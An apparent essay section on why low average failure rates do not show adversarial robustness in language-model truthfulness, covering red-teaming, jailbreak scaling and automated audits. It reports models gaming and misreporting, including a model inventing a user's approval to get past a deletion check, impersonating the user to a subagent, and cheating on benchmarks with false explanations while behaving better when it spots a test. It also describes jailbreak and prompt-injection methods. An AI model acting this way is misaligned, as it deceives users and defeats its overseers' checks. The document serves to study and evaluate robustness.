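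Part of the asymmetry has a simpler explanation. The models chose honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately. If every dilemma had this same 80% chance of an honest answer on each attempt, 80% of the deceptive answers would flip on a second attempt and only 20% of the honest ones, even if deception were no more fragile than honesty. Yuan and colleagues found better support for the theory in the model's reasoning. They compared equal numbers of cases that ended honestly and deceptively, and found that the model stayed with the honest option for longer stretches.

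The study also measured the advice models gave rather than their own assertions. A model that recommends silence about the teammate's work has encouraged deception but has not said anything false. The MASK results suggest that some of the lies models tell are less fragile, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lies were too concentrated on particular prompts for random sampling to explain all of them.

Even if most lies are fragile, that fragility protects mainly against attackers who don't search. Yuan and colleagues made random changes, whereas an attacker chooses them. An assistant could answer five rewordings of each question independently and give the majority answer. If each rewording has a 10% chance of producing a falsehood, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But an attacker can test messages in advance, discard those that stop working when reworded, and keep one that produces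 the falsehood 90% of the time in any wording. The majority is then wrong more than 99% of the time.

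## Why a low failure rate does not amount to adversarial robustness

In De and Pavuluri's pain-rating test, Gemini 2.5 Flash always abstained until a supposed doctor demanded a number, and then it usually made one up. A gap like this follows from the definitions of R(D) and W(A), together with one fact about actual models:

1. The ordinary failure rate weights each input by how often it occurs.
2. A rare enough input hardly affects the average, even if the model fails on it every time.
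3. An attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random from ordinary use.
4. Actual models have inputs like this, and attackers can find them.

The ordinary failure rate can therefore come as close to zero as anyone likes while W(A) stays at 1.

### From the average to the worst case

An input x that makes up a share D(x) of conversations adds D(x) × p(x) to the ordinary failure rate. No input can subtract from the rate, so

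p(x) ≤ R(D) / D(x)

Suppose that the medical assistant's ordinary failure rate is one in a million. If a question makes up one conversation in a thousand, the assistant can fail on it at most 0.1% of the time. But the assistant could fail every time on a question that makes up one conversation in a million without exceeding that average. A low average failure rate therefore protects people who ask common questions, but not necessarily those who ask rare ones.

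Almost all possible inputs are rare. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words. Even if only one in 10⁶⁰ of them is a sensible message, 10²⁰ remain. A service that received ten billion of these messages a day, without repeats, would take about 27 million years to receive them all.

Developers can also greatly reduce the average failure rate without fixing a particular weak input. If one user in ten million sends the fake doctor's message and the assistant always gives in, fixing every other error reduces R(D) to one in ten million but leaves W(A) at 1.

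This matters only if models have such inputs, which only experiments can establish. The wording effects in De and Pavuluri's study are evidence that they do. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) provides more evidence, from simulated users who pressed delusional claims on Claude Haiku 5.5 and two other models over many turns. Haiku affirmed claims in conversation that it criticised correctly when it saw them in isolation, so it did not lack the knowledge. When told to be honest, it pushed back explicitly but drifted back to affirming the claims within a few turns. The study is small, and most of its interventions used only one model, but it found a problem that a test made up of single questions would have missed.

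### One try or a thousand

Suppose that each message an attacker sends has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a negligent falsehood, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n messages succeeds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

- 10 messages: 1%
- 100 messages: 10%
- 1,000 messages: 63%
- 3,000 messages: 95%

A patient who asks three questions a year is unlikely to get a false answer from a model with a low failure rate. A script that sends the model 1,000 messages will probably get at least one, and an attacker who already knows which message works can get one on the first try.

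Real attempts are not independent, and some measurements of prompt injection show how much this matters. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. These tests measure whether the attacker can take control of what the model does, not whether the model tells the truth, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts, using attacks that Gray Swan had selected because they worked on many models. The last column is a calculation from the first:

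| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Assuming independence is a fair approximation here, though it overstates the attacker's chances. Rounding could explain the difference for Fable 5.1 but not for the other two. The likely reason is that successes cluster in certain scenarios, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lies clustered on certain MASK prompts.

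When successful attacks are concentrated in a few scenarios, an attacker who can identify those scenarios needs fewer attempts. In one test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Claude Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Five of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. An attacker who spread attempts evenly over the scenarios would need about 390 for a 50% chance of at least one success, compared with about 28 for an attacker who knew the weak scenario. Five successes are too few to make these figures precise, but the average success rate of 0.18% clearly doesn't describe the weak scenario or the other thirteen.

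### A fragile model can still be useful

A model that fails only on strange inputs may still serve ordinary users very well, and a buyer might reasonably prefer it to a more robust model that makes more mistakes in everyday use.

Suppose that a hospital can choose between two assistants:

- Assistant A states a negligent falsehood in 0.01% of ordinary conversations, but one odd string of characters always makes it fail.
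- Assistant B does so in 1% of ordinary conversations, and no attack succeeds more than 5% of the time.

In 10,000 ordinary conversations, A misleads roughly one person and B roughly a hundred. If a falsehood does as much harm in an ordinary conversation as under attack, A is the better choice as long as attackers who know the string account for less than about 1% of conversations. If a falsehood does ten times as much harm under attack, the threshold drops to about 0.1%.

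The hospital should worry much more about A if it lets the assistant browse, since an attacker could then reach many patients by putting the string on a single web page.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 moved in both directions

Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, the model improved on several measures of everyday truthfulness but became less honest under pressure.

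The improvements were measured mainly in an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions, based on some 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. In each session, one Claude model played the user and probed the model being tested, and another scored the result on several dozen traits. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool results and earlier messages significantly less than previous models. It was also less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. In a check of training episodes, its final report clearly contradicted its actions in 0.18% of cases, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same environments.

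On MASK, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. The drop came from cases where the system prompt steers the model towards a falsehood. Mythos 5.1 was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. It identified the claims as false in its reasoning but made them anyway, partly because it labelled the response "low-harm".

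Compared with its predecessors, Mythos 5.1 would probably summarise a company's files more truthfully, but an operator could probably also get it to mislead customers more easily, at least if the lies looked harmless.

Neither the audit nor MASK directly measures R(D) or W(A). The audit's scenarios include attempts at misuse and do not follow the distribution of real use, so Anthropic treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models. MASK averages over a fixed list of prompts. Also, not every measure of ordinary truthfulness improved. On the closed-book questions of AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more wrong answers and more right ones. Still, if truthfulness in routine work carried over to truthfulness under pressure, the audit and MASK scores should have moved together, and they did not.

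A model has to judge the harm of a false statement from the text it reads, and an attacker may have written that text. The model therefore can't be defended just because a false story about the pyramids hurts hardly anyone. A dishonest operator could claim that a pharmacist checks every answer before a patient sees it. There is some reason to expect this to work, because Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5 did in the audit. Those claims concerned harmful actions rather than false statements, but someone pretending to be a doctor also relies on a claim the model can't verify.

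### Rare in total, perhaps common in context

Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use its models. In less than 0.01% of completions, Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions to finish a task, sometimes by lying. In one case, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 made up a quotation from the user giving it. In another, a subagent (a second model that Fable 5.1 was directing) refused to post a code review without orders from the user. Fable 5.1 started a new subagent and told it, in the user's name, that the user had personally written the review, when the user had only said "post".

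The reported rate, below one in 10,000, is an average over all completions, most of which never run into such a check. If one completion in 5,000 does, an overall rate of one in 10,000 would mean that the model dishonestly gets around the check in half of those cases. Anthropic does not give the rate among completions that meet a check, which is the rate that matters to an attacker, who can set up the situation on purpose.

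Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of audit sessions, and regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural testing. Jones and colleagues' method of forecasting from the worst cases in a sample doesn't solve this problem, because an attacker's inputs come from a different distribution.

### What changed with version 5.2

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Early outside tests of Fable 5.2 suggest that a very low failure rate can hide considerable weaknesses.

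*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, LessWrong, 2026) describes results from an unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of its runs in most environments. It averaged about 10% overall, with nearly all the cheating in two environments, while the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged about 30%. Fable 5.2's explanations of the runs flagged by the grader were false, but they sounded so innocent that the flags at first looked like grader errors. The numbers it gave when describing its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did.

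In one environment where it did cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw. The tentative conclusion, after a couple of days' work, was that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5, and that its better score comes from recognising traps. If that is right, most of the benchmark measured how well Fable 5.2 recognises traps, and an attacker would do best to write messages that don't look like traps.

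A similar doubt applies to Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, an analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures, finds their wording confusing, and objects that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, a good audit score for Mythos 5.2 is weak evidence about its failure rate in ordinary use, let alone under attack.

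### Errors under random noise

So far, average-case and worst-case performance have seemed almost unrelated. In image recognition they are linked, which gives some support to the objection that lowering the failure rate also improves robustness.

Suppose someone adds random noise to a photograph, changing each pixel value by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy versions. If the boundary between correct and incorrect labels is flat, the photograph is zσ from the nearest error, where z is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability μ. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result in geometry, shows that a flat boundary is in one sense the best case, because at least half of the noisy photographs lie within zσ of an error whatever shape the region of errors has.

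A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so the random noise has a typical total length of about 388σ. By comparison:

- if 1% of noisy versions fail, the nearest error is 2.3σ away, about 1/170 of the length of the noise
- if one in a million fails, it is 4.8σ away, about 1/80 of that length

An attacker who chooses the direction can therefore cause an error with a change far smaller than the random noise that almost never causes one. The objection is correct that a lower failure rate moves errors further away, but reducing the rate by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the distance, so the link is too weak to rely on.

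The link between ordinary error rates and adversarial robustness is even weaker for language than for images. Nobody has a measure of distance between conversations comparable to the distance between two images, and users' messages are not a central message plus random noise. A similar link may hold for rewordings of a question. If 1% of them produce a falsehood, an attacker who tries a few hundred will probably find one. But the fake doctor's message is not a slight rewording of an ordinary patient's question, so a low error rate on rephrased patient questions would be little evidence of how a model would respond to it.

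### Can a prompt bring out any behaviour?

According to a more pessimistic argument, a suitable prompt can bring out any behaviour that a model has some chance of showing. If so, no model is adversarially robust unless its failure rate is exactly zero.

The argument treats a model as a mixture of two speakers, one truthful and one a liar, with a small weight α on the liar. The model reads a conversation as evidence about which of them is speaking. If each sentence of an attacker's prompt is L times as likely to come from the liar as from the truthful speaker, then after n sentences

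odds of the liar = α/(1 − α) × Lⁿ

If α is one in a million and L = 2, the attacker needs 20 sentences to bring the odds to about even and 27 to give the liar a weight above 99%. If the developers reduce α a millionfold, to one in a trillion, the attacker needs 40 sentences for even odds, only 20 more than before.

The mathematics is right, but it depends on several assumptions about the model and the attacker:

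- **The failures come from a liar that prompts can strengthen.** A positive probability alone is not enough. If a model states a falsehood once in a billion answers through bad luck in sampling, whatever the prompt, then W(A) is one in a billion.
- **The model treats the attacker's text as evidence about its own character.** A text predictor might, since a document that begins with lies will probably go on with them. Chat training may teach a model to treat a user's words as evidence about the user instead.
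- **The attacker can find sentences that favour the liar and send enough of them.** Hilton's second target allows only ten messages, though each can be long.
- **Nothing else intervenes.** A filter might end the conversation after the fifteenth sentence.

Luthra's tentative and untested explanation for the relapses resembles the mixture. The model may condition on its own earlier replies endorsing the user's claims, so that one correction cannot outweigh them. By contrast, Anthropic reports that a strong prompt-injection attacker succeeded on none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. By the 3/n rule, if those requests were independent, the success rate of these attacks on the model itself was probably below about 0.1%. But a safety filter had sent roughly 64% of all the requests, quite possibly the most dangerous ones, to an older model, and a different attacker might succeed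 more often.

The argument is best read as a warning that robustness depends on how training lowers the failure rate. If training only makes the liar less likely, the attacker's extra work grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the improvement. If training teaches the model not to take the attacker's sentences as a cue to lie, L falls towards 1 and the attack stops working. Both kinds of training could produce the same failure rate on ordinary inputs.

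### A billion conversations are also a search

A better reason for optimism is that ordinary use at a large scale is also a search for failures. If a service has a billion conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations happens about a hundred times a day. Users post surprising answers online, and others copy the prompts that produced them. A developer who lowers the failure rate therefore leaves fewer failures for users to find and pass on to attackers.

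Heavy traffic can have a large effect for weak inputs that people might send by accident. At a billion conversations a day, an input that occurs once in a billion conversations appears about once a day. One that occurs once in a trillion appears about once every 1,000 days, and the developers may well have replaced the model by then. Heavy traffic also helps developers find failures. Anthropic's monitoring found Fable 5.1's invented approval because it covered a great deal of traffic, and developers can fix such a case once they know about it.

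Ordinary users find only the errors that their own questions expose. They will find most of the errors about paracetamol, but very few that require a forged leaflet or a carefully built forty-turn conversation. A deliberate attacker concentrates on those. How much a lower failure rate protects against attack also depends on how the developers achieved it. Teaching the model to handle fake credentials removes a method of attack, whereas fixing only common arithmetic slips in dose calculations may lower the average failure rate just as much without removing any.

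A high ordinary failure rate does show that a model is not adversarially robust, because W(A) is at least R(D) if attackers can send whatever ordinary users send. It therefore makes sense to measure the ordinary rate first, since this takes less work than testing against attacks and can rule a model out.

### Interpolation and the human teenagers

These arguments all take the set of possible attacks, A, as fixed. A commenter on *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* questioned whether resistance to today's malicious users would carry over to the future, when A may be different.

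The commenter pictured a language model as something like a sophisticated lookup that answers a new question by interpolating, or blending its responses to similar questions from training. Such a model could answer the great majority of human questions honestly without ever having to extrapolate, or behave well in a situation unlike anything in its training. The commenter thought almost the whole problem of making AI do what people intend lay in extrapolation, and feared that researchers would get honest answers 98% of the time and conclude that they had solved 98% of the problem.

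Hilton agreed that this could go wrong. He suggested three things the commenter might mean: too little attention to robustness, too little attention to supervising models on questions that people cannot judge unaided, or a tendency to overstate the results. The commenter answered that withstanding "human teenagers" is only one kind of robustness, and asked Hilton to invent artificial problems that require kinds of generalisation that fine-tuning against the teenagers does not.

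Hilton replied that adversarial training already included such problems, since it involves searching for tasks that produce negligent falsehoods. The commenter objected that if the remedy is to add more labelled examples, the training distribution expands to cover the hard cases and the model is interpolating again. The commenter thought ordinary machine learning research would deal with that problem anyway.

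If new technology enlarges the set of possible attacks, a model's worst-case failure rate can't fall and may rise a lot, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic reports an example from prompt injection. An automated attacker trained against earlier Claude models succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Claude Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios. A newer version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% on the same scenarios. An older model answered some of the requests in Opus 5's place, but the new attacks also worked on Opus 5 itself. The attacker had also practised on the test scenarios, which real attackers usually can't do. Even so, the first attacker's low success rate would have been a very poor guide to how often the newer one succeeded.

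Hilton's reply is stronger if it is about finding failures rather than fixing them. Developers can search for failures in situations that no present user would create, then check whether training on some kinds of failure prevents other kinds that they left out. Whether such training only interpolates between its examples is therefore partly an empirical question. When Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes about school subjects, it also confessed to hidden goals in much longer tasks, which looks like more than interpolation. Mythos 5.1 is less encouraging. It reported more accurately on its own work, but still endorsed the claim that the moon landing was faked when a system prompt asked it to.

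Neither case provides much evidence about models far more capable than their supervisors. Another comment under Hilton's post compared the risk to parents convincing small children that Santa Claus exists, using methods that stop working as the children grow up. It left open the possibility that the techniques would keep working past human-level intelligence.

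## Red-team attacks: how failures are found

Red-teaming is a search, by people or machines, for inputs that make a model fail. If a red team finds an input x on which the medical assistant states a negligent falsehood with probability p(x), and a real attacker could send x, then W(A) is at least p(x). An unsuccessful search doesn't set an upper limit on W(A), because the worst input may be one that nobody tried. The reassurance it gives depends on who searched, what they looked for and how long they searched.

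### What a red team needs

A red team that targets truthfulness needs a source of truth or of elicited belief, a rule for what counts as success, and a budget. A red team that targets harmful content often doesn't need a source of truth or belief, because a grader can see from the reply alone that a model has explained how to make a poison. For example, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, put models under growing pressure over several rounds, using deadlines, deception and conflicts of interest. They scored the text of the replies with a toxicity classifier, templates for unsafe recommendations and a list of refusal phrases. None of these would catch the medical assistant's error, because "the limit is 4 grams" and "the limit is 6 grams" are equally polite and neither is a refusal.

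The truth can come from several places:

- **A known answer.** Ren and colleagues built each MASK question around a fact that they had already established.
- **The record of the session.** In one of Anthropic's transcripts, an early version of Mythos 5.1 reported that its new strategy for a computer game won decisively in its test runs. It had no way of running code in that chat, so the transcript alone proves the claim false.
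- **Elicited belief.** MASK uses this as well, to tell lies from sincere errors.
- **Internal activity.** Anthropic applied a tool that describes a model's internal activity in English to the same transcript, and the descriptions mentioned made-up results. If they are accurate, the model was lying and not just confused.

An attack should count as a success only if the model sincerely asserts something false. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to make another model produce chosen sentences, and some of the attackers learned mainly to ask the target to repeat the sentence. A model that repeats a false sentence on request has not sincerely asserted it. The rule for success also has to cover hedged statements. In MASK, "all scientific evidence indicates" counts as taking a position, but "some people say" does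 not.

The rule must also specify which replies to check. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) trains an attacker to carry out jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse) over several turns. A judge looks only at the last reply to decide whether the attack succeeded. That makes sense if the attacker wants one usable set of instructions. But under Hilton's second target, a falsehood in the third reply counts as a failure even if the model corrects it in the tenth.

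Even graders of harmful content can be badly wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three open models. One attack translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% under a grader that only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% under a language model that judged whether the reply was a specific and convincing answer. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

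### Human red teams

Human experts can judge for themselves whether an answer is true. A pharmacist recognises a wrong dose immediately and knows which drug combinations confuse people. People also write more natural attacks. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts written by language models because details such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe" can make a request look like a test. But experts are expensive and can try only a limited number of messages.

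Red-teamers' findings also depend on their instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Some instructions only asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and divided it into categories. Participants ranged from members of the public to licensed professionals, and the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

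To measure how instructions affect red-team attacks, Feffer and colleagues rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions. They gave each version to the same attacking model and launched 22,500 attacks on five open models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they were in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they defined it.

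The attackers in this experiment were language models looking for harmful content, so the same patterns may not hold for people looking for falsehoods. But what a red team finds surely still depends on what it looks for. A team told to look for wrong doses may never ask the assistant whether it really checked the patient's records, in which case its report will contain no false claims about checking records.

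### Language models as attackers

Most red-teaming research is now automated, including 190 of the efforts that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. In an early example from 2022, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned one language model to attack another and gave it a one-sentence instruction. In a common later design, the attacking model receives the target's reply and a grader's verdict after each attempt, then rewrites its message.

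Li, Chowdhury and colleagues aimed this kind of attack at falsehoods. Their target was Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, and they took their list of falsehoods from the wrong answers in TruthfulQA:

1. They collected ordinary prompts and the target's replies, and trained an attacker on the pairs in reverse, so that it learned to guess which prompt would produce a given reply.
2. A second model wrote replies that would support each false answer, and the attacker wrote prompts to draw those replies out.
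3. They compared the attacker's prompts in pairs and trained it to prefer whichever made the desired reply more likely.
4. They repeated the training while penalising prompts like those from earlier rounds, which pushed the attacker to find new strategies.

With 25 prompts per false answer, the attacker got the target to support 85% of the false answers. Pooling 75 prompts from three versions of the attacker raised this to 93%. Steps 3 and 4 added little, since an attacker without them reached 82%.

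In this design, every answer on the list was known to be false, so the grader only had to decide whether the reply supported it. However, the attacker can find only falsehoods that somebody has already written down. The success rate may also overstate how untruthful the target is. In one published example, the attacker wrote as someone turning into a vampire and the target joined in, which most readers would take as fiction. In a more convincing example, the attacker asked how matadors provoke bulls, and the target replied that the colour of the cape helps to make them charge.

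Attackers trained by reinforcement learning learn whatever the judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trained its attacker with one judge and tested it with both that judge and a second one. Training generally made the attack stronger, but sometimes by very little. According to the second judge, GPT-5.4-mini scored 84.0% against the trained attacker and 84.4% against an untrained one. A second judge is even more important for truthfulness, because if the first wrongly treats 6 grams as the limit, it rewards the attacker whenever the assistant correctly says 4.

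### Anthropic's automated audit

An auditing agent is a language model that holds whole conversations with its target and decides what to try next. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 used two, Claude Mythos 5 and a "helpful-only" version of it without the usual safeguards. Each agent investigated each of the roughly 2,100 conversational scenarios once, for a total of about 4,100 investigations.

Within an investigation, the agent can:

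- write the system prompt, play the user, and invent tools and their results
- insert replies into the conversation as if the target had written them
- return to an earlier point and try something else, so that one investigation may contain dozens of conversations
- in some scenarios, give the target an isolated computer with real tools, sometimes loaded with copies of Anthropic's own code

Mythos 5 then acts as the judge. Eight of the traits that it scores concern misleading users:

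- deceiving the user intentionally and unprompted
- flattering or agreeing too much
- encouraging delusions
- avoiding controversial topics
- misrepresenting files, tool results or earlier messages
- leaving out important facts
- failing to disclose its own bad or lazy work
- claiming falsely that a task is complete

The list includes evasion and omission, which need not involve any false statement. It also includes misrepresenting files and falsely claiming to have finished a task, which are much closer to negligent falsehoods and which the judge can check against the transcript. No measure on the list is specifically for errors about the outside world, such as a wrong dose. Anthropic tests factual knowledge separately, with closed-book questions.

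The audit searches for failures as an attacker would, but it reports averages, which are a poor guide to W(A). If one investigation out of 4,100 got the worst possible score of 10, it would raise the average by less than 0.003 points. The worst transcript is the most useful output for W(A), but a failure in it counts only under a threat model that gives the attacker powers similar to the auditor's. A patient, for example, can't normally write the system prompt.

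Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots:

- simulated scenarios may not unfold as real ones would
- flaws in the simulated computers may reveal that the situation is a test
- the audit has limited coverage of very long tasks and conversations
- an investigator playing the part of other AI agents may not behave as they would
- most investigations are in English
- the audit does not look for subtle misbehaviour after a jailbreak
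- it needs more scenarios in which the task is impossible

The gap in long conversations seems especially serious for truthfulness, because Claude Haiku 5.5 drifted back to affirming delusions in Luthra's study. Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the assessment. According to its review, the list left out some gaps known inside the company, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours.

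A Claude model may be biased when it judges another Claude model. Anthropic checks whether its models grade a transcript more leniently when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos 5.1 does, by 0.1 points out of 10, and it is the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. Mythos 5, the judge in this audit, therefore seems fairly impartial in this respect. The check would not reveal a misconception that the judge shares with the model it is grading, since the judge would mark the false claim as true.

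### How success grows with the number of tries

The clearest measurements of persistence come from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack makes random changes to a harmful request, such as scrambling letters or switching capitals, and sends up to N versions until one of them works. They tried it on 159 requests. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, the share of requests that succeeded was:

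- 0.6% with a single, unaltered request
- 41% with 100 altered versions
- 78% with 10,000

If every request had been equally hard, a success rate of 41% after 100 tries would have implied 99.5% after 1,000. The actual rate rose much more slowly because the easy requests succeeded early and the remaining ones were harder.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve with a power law,

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

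where a and b are constants for each model. Every tenfold increase in N multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures above give a factor of about 0.53, which implies a success rate of roughly 62% after 1,000 tries and 88% after 100,000. Using only the first 1,000 tries, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that proved easiest to break.

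*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law. Averaging over requests with different chances of success can produce curves of about this shape, so a good fit is not evidence of a deeper law. Extending the curve by a factor of ten, as Hughes and colleagues did, seems safe, but extending it by a factor of a thousand seems risky.

The number of tries also means little unless either the messages or the model's replies vary, as *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out. If an assistant always gives the same answer to the same message, sending it 1,000 times amounts to one attempt. The paper recommends reporting how many distinct responses the attack received. In the tests by Hughes and colleagues, 500 altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as 500 copies of the original, depending on the model.

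More tries also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of true answers, and an attack counts as successful if the grader flags any of 100 replies. Even if the model never stated a falsehood, about 63% of questions would appear to have produced one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The choice of grader can also change the result substantially. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 undisguised harmful requests 100 times. With one try per request, none succeeded. After 100 tries, the success rate was 100% with a grader that looked for refusal phrases and 50% with a stricter one. Some of the replies were incoherent or irrelevant.

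Hughes and colleagues dealt with this by reading every flagged reply themselves. Checking for falsehoods this way would take longer, because someone would have to look up each claim.

### Why a success rate needs a budget

Unless the attack budget is stated, "the attack success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet" could mean 0.6%, 41% or 78%. Even the ranking of attacks can depend on the budget. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an open model. Repeatedly rewording a request, with up to 25 replies allowed, had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than a science-fiction template with only one. When both were allowed five replies, the template's success rate was 50 points higher. The researchers had also cut the number of separate rewording searches from five to one, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal.

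Equal numbers of tries can have very different costs. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore counted the arithmetic operations that each attack used. They compared ready-made templates, rewriting by an attacking model, and gradient search, which uses the target's internal parameters to look for a string of characters that breaks it. Some of their results for two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with up to ten steps per attack, were:

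| Target | Attack | Success rate | Trillions of operations to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Templates | 99% | 8 |
| 7 billion parameters | Templates | 94% | 23 |
| 7 billion parameters | Rewriting | 97% | 39 |
| 7 billion parameters | Gradient search | 73% | 400 |

Templates had almost the same success rate on both models, but breaking the larger one took nearly three times as much computing power. Part of that difference arises because Ehghaghi and colleagues include the computing power used to run the target, which makes a bigger model look more robust just for being more computationally demanding.

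Comparing attacks on the same model is more informative. Gradient search used about 17 times as much computing power as templates and still succeeded less often, so a red team that used only gradient search would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness. Safety training can also protect against one attack while making another more effective. Against a safety-trained version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, rewriting succeeded 75% of the time, down from 98% for the original, but gradient search succeeded 67% of the time, up from 36%.

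Computing power is only a rough measure of what an attacker has to spend. An attacker using a hosted model pays per message and may lose the account after a few suspicious ones. Still, an attack can cost very little. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on a run of 100 tries against GPT-4o that reached a 50% success rate. Combining methods also lowers the budget an attacker needs. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding a second known technique cut the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 274.

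### Hilton's second target as a test

Few targets for truthfulness specify how many attempts an attacker gets, but the second target in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* does. Each AI researcher can send the model 10 messages, and 90% of the researchers must fail to get a negligent falsehood from it.

To test this, a developer could draw n researchers at random, give each of them one conversation, and have a grader check every unhedged claim the assistant makes. If 10% of such researchers could succeed, the chance that all n would fail is 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 researchers and 4.7% for 29. So if 29 randomly chosen researchers all fail, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such researchers would fail. If one succeeds, the developer needs a sample of 46 to say the same, and if two succeed, 61.

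The test is harsh on a model that only just meets Hilton's first target. With five claims per reply, 29 conversations contain 1,450 claims. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one negligent falsehood among them is 77%, even if nobody attacks the model.

A pass would still leave a lot open:

- **Skilled attackers.** Suppose that one researcher in twenty knows a trick that always works. A random sample of 29 has a 23% chance of including none of them, and a developer who recruits volunteers from a single laboratory may miss them more often.
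- **More messages.** The 29 researchers send 290 messages in all. By the 3/n rule, if the messages are independent, a clean result shows only that fewer than about 1% of such messages succeed. At 1%, someone who sent 300 messages would have a 95% chance of getting a falsehood.
- **Automated search.** A program can send those 300 messages cheaply, learn from the replies and keep whatever works.

The researchers also need a reason to try hard, because 29 people competing for a prize provide much stronger evidence than 29 who each chat politely for ten minutes.

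### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack shows that a particular attacker, with a certain kind of access and budget, did not produce a falsehood that the grader recognised. How much this should raise confidence in the model depends on how likely the red team was to find a weakness if there was one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant has a serious weakness. If the red team would find such a weakness 80% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to about 17%. If the red team would find it 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%.

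Developers rarely know this detection rate, but they can estimate it by training a model with a known weakness and checking whether the red team finds it. Højmark and colleagues did something similar by testing their method on models with a known history. The estimate will be too high if real weaknesses are harder to find than planted ones.

Tests based on known attacks tend to understate the risk, mainly because attackers adapt. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences. The failure rates originally reported for most of them were near zero, but attacks designed around each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time.

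Attackers can also practise on an open model, where the developer of the model they intend to attack can't see this practice. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues trained an attacker only against Llama-3.1 8B, and its prompts worked on 26% of harmful requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and up to 28% of those to GPT-4o. These rates fell to between 0% and 8% when the attacker's early training used synthetic conversations instead of real ones, so prompts are far from guaranteed to transfer between models.

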